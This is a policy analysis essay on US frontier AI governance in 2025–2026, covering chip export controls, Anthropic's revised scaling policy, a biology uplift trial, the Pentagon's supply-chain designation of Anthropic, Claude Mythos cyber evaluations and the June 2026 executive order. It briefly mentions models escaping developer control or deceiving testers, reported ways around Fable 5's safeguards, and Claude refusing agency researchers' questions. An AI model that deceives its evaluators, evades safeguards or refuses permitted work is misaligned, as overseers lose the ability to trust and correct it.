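Attaching a measure to a must-pass defense bill greatly improves its chances, but that can't be the whole explanation. Supporters of overriding state AI laws tried to use the previous year's defense bill and failed. So did Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, whose GAIN AI Act would have let American companies buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Nvidia lobbied against the act with the White House's support, and negotiators removed it from the bill.

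Competition with China is an argument for chip export controls and against safety rules for models. A senator can defend export controls as protecting America's lead, but has to explain why requiring OpenAI or Anthropic to report incidents wouldn't endanger it. Most of the direct cost of export controls also falls on Nvidia and foreign makers of chipmaking equipment. Frontier developers buy chips, and may find them easier to get if fewer go to China.

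Chip controls are also easier to write. The Commerce Department already licenses exports, and officials can count chips and measure their computing power. A law on model safety has to define a dangerous ability, decide who tests for it, and settle what happens to state laws. Chip controls don't raise that last issue, because states have no export policies for Congress to override. They also do nothing about an American model that escapes its developer's control, so officials can adopt them without settling the hardest questions about frontier AI or confronting the companies most likely to object.

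These advantages all existed in 2025, when Banks lost. A year later he again used the defense bill, this time for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which grew out of his earlier effort. By then Congress had seen the licensing records and the reports about Megaspeed, and Nvidia had lost much of its standing in Washington. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, still argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the bill should leave out chip provisions, which he thought would harm the industry. But Nvidia's own objections had weakened. An industry group it belonged to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, yet on 30 November, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas customers to run software that can track where its chips are.

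## Anthropic's weakened pledge, the Pentagon dispute and the charge that government is slow

Officials have no way to measure a model's danger as simply as they can count chips. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published on 19 September 2023, was partly an attempt to give them one. It set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic hoped its evidence about those thresholds would eventually persuade governments to act. In February 2026 the company wrote that this effort had largely failed, and it weakened its pledge. That month it also refused a Defense Department demand to lift limits on the military use of its models, and this time the government responded within weeks.

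### How Anthropic hoped to bring governments in

The RSP consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it could not yet tell what safeguards much more capable models would need.

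According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company planned to install safeguards itself when a model reached an important threshold, then use what it had learned about the model to argue that other companies and governments should act too. Later thresholds might require safeguards that one company could not provide, such as reliably stopping misuse by foreign states. Anthropic hoped that by then "the world would clearly see the dangers" and governments would help.

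Some of this worked. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks. States such as California then wrote the idea into law.

But the thresholds did not produce federal action. Anthropic's models had clearly approached some of them, but the company could not tell from its tests whether the models had crossed them. It took precautions anyway, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case to present to others. It also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and pointed out that it could not meet the highest requirements, such as RAND's SL5 security standard, alone.

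Williams and Freund describe another problem, which had nothing to do with the government. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to pay for very expensive safeguards or even to pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Officials could therefore have taken such a declaration seriously, but they could not have learned much from its absence.

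### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic had described the old policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. It kept Anthropic's existing safeguards and mostly weakened what the company had promised to do later.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
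| Pausing | Implied promise to pause if safeguards were not ready | No promise, although Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting weights from state hackers (RAND's SL4) | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI research | A model that can fully automate an entry-level Anthropic researcher's job | A model that can fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
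| Public documents | Reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by pointing to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before having to act on it. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported.

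The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. The first version of the RSP let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". A later version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic also made a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund doubt that the company would ever have paused, but they regret losing the promise because a pause would have been a credible warning that could have led others to act. If Anthropic describes the risk as unacceptable in a report but defends releasing the model anyway, the report will not have the same effect.

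Version 3.0 therefore gives a government trying to learn about frontier models more information but a weaker warning. Risk Reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if it decides that they pose significant extra risks. However, Anthropic mostly assesses itself, and the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

### A trial with 153 novices

A careful test can leave the question open, as happened in biology. Six days before version 3.0 came out, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of the laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported. The study's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

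The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group, with 77 people, could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that look for dangerous requests. The other 76 people had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that modeled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

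The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. With so few successes, the difference means very little, since two more in the AI group would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

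The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results favored the AI group. In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the fact, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

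People who doubt the danger can point out that 73 of the 77 people with unfiltered frontier models failed to finish the core tasks, in a laboratory already equipped for them. The models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

People worried about the danger can answer that students with four hours of AI training are a poor stand-in for a determined attacker with some expertise. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The results came out almost six months after the trial ended, and by then the models were out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

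The trial need not change either side's mind, because they disagree largely about who bears the burden of proof. It doesn't help a government that must show a model is dangerous before regulating it. It also doesn't help a developer that must show its model is safe, because it cannot rule out a doubling of novices' chances. Version 3.0 recommends the stricter standard, with the burden on developers, for the whole industry. At each threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, and ideally an outside body should judge that argument.

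Unclear evidence therefore explains well why Congress has not required companies to get licenses or pause development, since those rules are expensive if the danger turns out to be small. But it does not explain why Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement, which would have supplied evidence.

### Was the government slow?

Anthropic contrasted slow government action with "rapid advances in AI capabilities". METR, a research group that tests AI models, publishes one measure of those advances. It estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The table lists these time horizons beside the main federal acts. All but the last figure come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

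| Date | Federal act | Federal reporting duty on frontier developers | Time horizon of a leading model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | Biden signs Order 14110 | Ordered | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes it | None | 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February) |
| June–July 2025 | Commerce renames the Safety Institute; the White House publishes its Action Plan | None | 214 minutes (GPT-5, released in August) |
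| December 2025 | Trump signs Order 14365 against state AI laws | None | 320 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | None | None | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Between the first RSP and version 3.0, the time horizon grew roughly 200-fold, which shows that the technology was changing quickly but not that the danger grew by the same factor. The number is imprecise because METR corrected its method in March 2026, lowering the figures for recent models by up to 20%, and the table mixes values from before and after the correction. The measure also requires success only half the time, which is far from reliable. Most importantly, METR's tasks are largely software problems with clear answers, so a longer time horizon doesn't show that a model is better at helping a novice grow a virus.

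The federal government acted quickly and then reversed itself, which "slowly" does not quite describe. Biden signed his order 41 days after Anthropic published its first RSP, which is very fast for any government, and Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. By February 2026 the federal government required less of frontier developers than it had in late 2023, so Anthropic could have made a stronger complaint than slowness.

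Congress was slow to act on AI, but not by historical standards. ChatGPT had been available for a little over three years when Anthropic complained. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, and Congress passed its first aviation safety law, the Air Commerce Act, in 1926. Karl Benz patented his car in 1886, and Congress didn't pass a vehicle safety law until 1966, when about 50,000 people a year were dying on the roads.

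These precedents excuse a slow Congress only if AI resembles cars and aircraft. Cars killed people one crash at a time, so each year of delay did limited harm, and states had been registering vehicles and licensing drivers for decades. The 1926 law also had the support of the aviation industry, which needed passengers to trust aircraft. Some AI developers now ask for federal rules for a similar reason. But aircraft in 1926 were still recognizably improved versions of the Wrights' machine, and if legislators took 23 years over frontier AI, they would be writing rules for something they can't now describe.

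### The arguments for waiting

Anthropic's experience supports the argument that early rules may aim at the wrong target. Its old policy listed cyber operations only as an ability under assessment, and version 3.0 dropped the references to them. Just over three months later, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had proved unusually good at finding software flaws, Trump signed an order whose threshold covered only cyber abilities. Anthropic also had to clarify its new AI research threshold in April because readers found it ambiguous, and it revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons in May. Congress might take years to correct mistakes like these, which a company can fix in weeks.

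This is a strong argument against writing detailed thresholds into a statute, but a much weaker one against a duty to report test results and incidents, which doesn't require legislators to guess which ability will matter.

Another argument is that existing law already applies. Fraud and computer hacking are crimes whether or not someone uses AI to commit them, and Commerce showed in June 2026 that it could use export law to cut off access to a model at once. But most of these powers are useful only after officials learn about a problem, and they don't require a developer to tell anyone that its model has started deceiving its testers.

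People who expect AI to spread slowly think the government has time to adapt, because businesses take years to reorganize around a new technology. The novice trial gives them some support, since models that did well on written biology tests were much less useful in the laboratory. But slow adoption is more reassuring about jobs than about security, because a hacker can misuse a model before hospitals and law firms adopt it.

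The last reply is that Anthropic had an interest in blaming the government. It was abandoning a promise that might have hurt it badly, and a hostile political climate was a convenient reason. The timing is somewhat suspicious. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the AI research threshold. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one. However, it had by then published the kind of risk report that crossing the old threshold would have required, although it judged that its model had not crossed it.

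In a related criticism, Williams and Freund argue that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic ought to push for it harder than it has. But they agree that the problem is real. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

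The dates mostly support Anthropic's description of federal policy, whatever its motives. Those motives matter more to its claim that politics forced the change to its pledge. Two of its other reasons, unclear tests and the perverse incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, would have remained under a friendlier government.

### The Pentagon's demand

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, on classified systems. It wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper article drawing on Reuters and Al Jazeera, reports that in February 2026 the company refused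 a request from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The label allowed the department to stop its contractors, as well as its own staff, from using Claude in defense work. Officials normally reserve the label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

The department had a serious argument that elected officials, unlike a software company, answer to voters for how the armed forces fight, and that a commander needs to know a system will not refuse an order during an operation. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader list than the two limits Anthropic describes. "Well, who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" he asked, in remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely”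 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to act on that concern by buying from another company. The dispute was over the much harsher step of labeling Anthropic a security risk. The same account cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after talks with the company collapsed. If that is right, officials did not treat the risk as urgent.

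### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation made under a defense procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. She found no credible threat and called the measure "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). In her view, the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing its position. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

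The Pentagon needed only one of its two designations to be upheld. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the one made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's reading of the procurement law, under which a supplier must have a bad motive. The majority held that the 2018 act does not require one, so Claude could be a risk even if Anthropic meant no harm. The dissenting judge thought that both laws required malice. The rulings do conflict over free speech, because the appeals court rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation.

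The majority relied on fairly modest evidence. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it.

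On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November.

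The federal government engaged quickly with a frontier developer in this dispute, but it did so to remove the company's limits on its models. The dispute also weakens the idea that officials wait for clear evidence before acting. Hegseth acted on a few refusals and a worry about what might happen in a future operation. A buyer can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a regulator because it can choose its suppliers, but this designation also restricted what other companies could use.

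The dispute may also make Anthropic's original plan harder to carry out. That plan depended on developers telling the government what they had learned about dangerous models, and developers have a reason to share less if they expect others to use their warnings against them. When a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court in November to side with the Pentagon, it cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

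## Claude Mythos and the executive order of June 2026

While the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court, a new model gave other officials a reason to work with the company. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but limited access to about 50 organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to show such models to the government early.

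### What the tests of Mythos found

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Mythos found thousands of zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers.

Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In the simpler kind, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level versions, and Mythos succeeded at them 73% of the time. The harder kind simulates an attack on a whole company network. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It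 completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

These networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no staff defending them and lacked common security tools, and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, up from three. The improvement on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

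### Why hacking moved officials more than biology

The biology trial published that February had not led to any comparable federal measure for frontier developers. One likely reason is that its result was unclear, whereas the cyber tests showed a model doing something no earlier model had done. The cyber tests were also quicker. A tester can run a simulated break-in ten times and publish the results while the model is still new, but the biology trial took too long for that.

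Hacking also threatened institutions that senior officials were responsible for. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported on 18 June that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. He took his concerns to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who helped reopen contact with Anthropic.

The government also had a practical reason to seek early access to the model. Hackers and network owners look for the same flaws, and whoever finds them first has the advantage, so early access could help officials protect federal networks. The benefits of early access are less obvious for a model that might help someone make a biological virus.

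The timing fits the explanation that officials act where a danger is easiest to demonstrate. The episode also resembles a focusing event in most respects, because the government acted within weeks on the type of risk Mythos had exposed, using an idea specialists had already proposed. It differs in that officials responded to a demonstration and didn't wait for a disaster.

### April and May 2026

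The administration's first known move was to restrict access. On 30 April it blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, according to the law firm Jones Walker. At about the same time, White House officials described their early plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported.

Officials disagreed about how far the government should go in reviewing new AI models. Some wanted it to see models before their release but have no power to block them. According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft of the order would have made the review mandatory. Some officials publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs. The White House's cyber office was working on a separate requirement for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The order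 Trump eventually signed contains no similar testing requirement.

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models. CAISI already had such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so the government could now test models from five leading developers without a new order. CAISI was also reportedly forming a task force with other agencies for classified evaluations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*.

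Some of Trump's own supporters also pressed for stricter rules. Days before the planned signing, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives wrote to him asking for mandatory testing of advanced models. Their letter makes party identity a weaker explanation for delay.

### The cancelled signing

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

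David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser earlier that year, had called the president. Frazier and Rozenshtein date the call to Thursday morning, but Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, drawing on Politico, dates it to Wednesday night. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes an overnight campaign that also included Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Musk's involvement is a little surprising, since his company xAI had agreed to government testing two weeks earlier.

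Sacks reportedly told Trump that the companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might later become mandatory. Trump gave reporters a similar reason, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Politico reported that several chief executives couldn't attend and planned to send deputies, which may have made the event less attractive to Trump.

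Trump's stated reason is hard to reconcile with the draft, because any developer that feared losing time to China could have refused the review and released its model. The draft could threaten the American lead only if companies felt unable to refuse, or if the government later made the review compulsory, which was Sacks's point. Anthropic and OpenAI found out in June that this risk was real.

The cancellation is some of the best evidence of industry influence in this period. Trump had been ready to sign but changed his mind after private calls, and no new facts about the technology explain the change. But the industry was divided. Several of the largest developers had been working with the White House on its plans, and a few well-connected people outside that process delayed the order by only 12 days.

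### Draft and signed text

Trump signed the order privately on 2 June. In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) calls its text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft, and a comparison of the two versions confirms this, showing only two differences apart from small changes of wording. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, down from up to 90 in the draft. It also has the agencies consult the director of NIST through the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, rather than directly.

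The draft set an access period of 90 days, though some accounts describe it as anything from 14 to 90. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that some industry officials had asked for 14 days. The signed order gives the government 30 days.

Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the 30-day period as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. Jones Walker takes the shorter review as a sign that the administration saw the review as harmful to competitiveness and never as a real safeguard. That doesn't follow, because a shorter review may still find the most serious problems.

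The government may also lack the staff for long reviews. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. If all six had qualified for a 90-day review, the government would have been reviewing about six models at any one time, compared with about two under 30-day reviews.

Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", since Trump signed practically the same document anyway. That seems right if Sacks's aim was to stop the government from having a settled role in model releases. The only concession in the text that the industry gained from the calls was a shorter review period.

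### How the order works

Most of the order concerns the government's own computers. Within 30 days, officials had to prioritize defending military, national security and civilian federal systems, and help hospitals, banks and utilities get AI tools for cyber defense. The attorney general must also prioritize prosecuting people under existing law for using AI in hacking and related crimes.

The order also created an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", led by the Treasury Department, that companies can choose to join. A model like Mythos can report flaws faster than a software maker can check and repair them. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real, and decide which to repair first. Frazier and Rozenshtein find it odd that the Treasury leads this work, since other agencies specialize in cybersecurity. They suspect the choice reflects Bessent's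 large role in the response to Mythos.

Section 3, which deals with the models themselves, sets out a process with several steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests for measuring a model's cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
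4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets and the model itself.
5. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model before the public does.

Several descriptions of the order, including the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), give the period as 30 days before public release. The White House's published text ends the period at the model's release to other trusted partners. It sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before public release, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days.

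The choice of partners gives officials more influence than the word "voluntary" suggests. An early look at a powerful model could help a bank find its own weaknesses before its competitors find theirs, but the order contains no criteria for who gets one. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that officials could use this power against companies in conflict with the administration. The White House, however, says in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

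Section 3(c) bars only the use of section 3 to require licensing or preclearance, so it does not rule out the government stopping a release by other means. Section 5 preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws, including export control law.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The Commerce Department used that law ten days after the signing. Its letter of 12 June about foreign nationals led Anthropic to suspend two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic decided to apply the suspension to everyone, including American customers. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days.

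The dispute was about reported ways around the models' safeguards. Axios also reports that Amazon had raised concerns with Bessent about safety at Anthropic, and that Lutnick signed the letter. The report doesn't establish that Amazon's complaint led to the letter. By 18 June, Anthropic and the administration were discussing whether to lift the controls, while officials quarreled among themselves. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's side thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

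The suspension changed what the June order meant to developers, because a company deciding whether to accept a voluntary review now knew that the government could shut down its product within days if relations went badly. The suspension did not come from the order itself. The order's voluntary framework did not yet exist, and it would have given Commerce no power to impose a suspension.

Two common explanations for federal reluctance, economic growth and rivalry with China, don't fit this episode. An administration interested mainly in growth would not have cut off a leading American product from every foreign customer, especially while running a program to promote American AI exports. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios that the suspension showed the strategy behind that program was "no longer relevant to decision makers". Rivalry with China can't explain the breadth of the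 letter, which also covered citizens of allied countries.

Ball also thought the courts might eventually have to settle the limits of this power. The blogger Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, quotes him as saying that the most important legal questions in AI all relate to the First Amendment. If judges decided that making or distributing a frontier model is protected expression, the government would find it much harder to restrict one. Ball acknowledged that national security concerns would make such a case difficult to win.

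### OpenAI's delayed launch

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. Instead, it previewed the model with a small group of partners and shared their identities with the government, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, 12 days after the preview, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

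The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of Trump, argues that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible but impossible to confirm from outside. OpenAI already had a testing agreement with the government and described the request as part of their ongoing engagement, so it might have agreed anyway. But Altman's complaint shows that the request changed the company's plans.

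| Model | What the government did | What followed | State of the voluntary framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | Blocked wider access on 30 April | Anthropic expanded access from about 50 to 200 organizations on 2 June | Trump signed the order on the day access expanded |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals on 12 June | Anthropic shut down both for all customers | Unfinished |
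| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited preview in June | OpenAI received clearance for a broad launch by 8 July | Unfinished |

Officials therefore handled all three cases without the framework the order had promised. The handling of GPT-5.6 came closest to the planned process, with early government involvement and a group of trusted partners. This suggests that officials and companies were following the order's general idea before anyone had settled the rules.

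### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies 60 days, which ended on 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Outsiders could not check whether the framework was finished on time, because the White House would not publish it or say when companies would start using it.

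Officials explained the framework to invited companies the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). People briefed on those meetings said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." Companies are expected to submit models that are nearly ready for release. During the government's 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments that log everyone who uses them, and several officials from different parts of the administration would take part in the review.

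If those accounts are accurate, the framework may be broader than the order, which defines covered models only by their cyber abilities. A model dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology might qualify as a national security risk under the framework. But the terms are so vague that a developer outside the talks couldn't tell whether its model qualified.

The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a serious gap because a developer that discovers a problem can't take back the copies, whereas it can withdraw or repair a closed model, as Anthropic did when it shut down Fable 5. An early review would therefore be more valuable for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. However, the most capable American models in mid-2026 were closed, and many open models came from Chinese developers that would have had little reason to take part.

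Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff attended the briefing and that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, an advocate of open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Nvidia liked the outcome, but that is weak evidence that Huang caused it, because officials who opposed regulation could have reached the same decision without him.

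The benchmark could reasonably be kept secret, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worried American officials. These risks don't justify hiding who conducts the reviews, how they choose trusted partners, or what a developer can do if it disagrees. The White House official acknowledged that the framework was not classified, but said that didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

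Secrecy could also keep companies away. People in the industry told Semafor that some firms officials hadn't briefed might decline to take part because they knew too little about the process (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*). Critics who disagree about regulation also objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, said a public rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes such rules, predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

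The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, lists which models the framework covers as an open question. The public record therefore doesn't show how many models have gone through the finished process, or whether a review has ever led a developer to change a model.

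### How much policy changed

The law firm Crowell & Moring calls the order the furthest the federal government had gone into the AI market. Biden's 2023 order called for reports and test results but not for the models themselves. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, describes the 2026 order as the second Trump administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance. The White House, however, denied that it was overseeing AI models.

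This comparison with Biden's order is fair if it covers only what the government asks for. Direct access lets officials run their own tests instead of relying on a developer's account. But the June order has much less legal force because it asks companies to volunteer, and a company with something to hide could avoid a request much more easily than a duty to report.

Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed Trump's admission that AI was dangerous, but said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Jones Walker made the same criticism more precisely, noting that the framework has tests, an official who decides which models qualify, and a review period, but does not let officials refuse a release. Much of what it offers was already available through CAISI's agreements. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, described it as about as modest as a federal intervention could be. They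 took Trump's initial refusal to sign it as a sign that this administration would accept nothing stronger than voluntary measures.

They wrote that in May. In June the administration forced one developer to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay a launch, which the Center for American Progress calls licensing in all but name. "Licensing" is a little strong, because officials used three different methods in three cases and nothing suggests that every developer now needs permission. But it is closer to the truth than the claim that nothing had changed, since officials who had promised not to interfere with the industry were now deciding when some of its most important products could go on sale.

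After Mythos, the change was mostly that officials became willing to use existing powers on frontier models. The order added no duty for developers, and Commerce used existing export law against Anthropic. A president who decided to be less strict could reverse this practice as quickly as Trump had ended Biden's reporting requirement, and without publishing anything.

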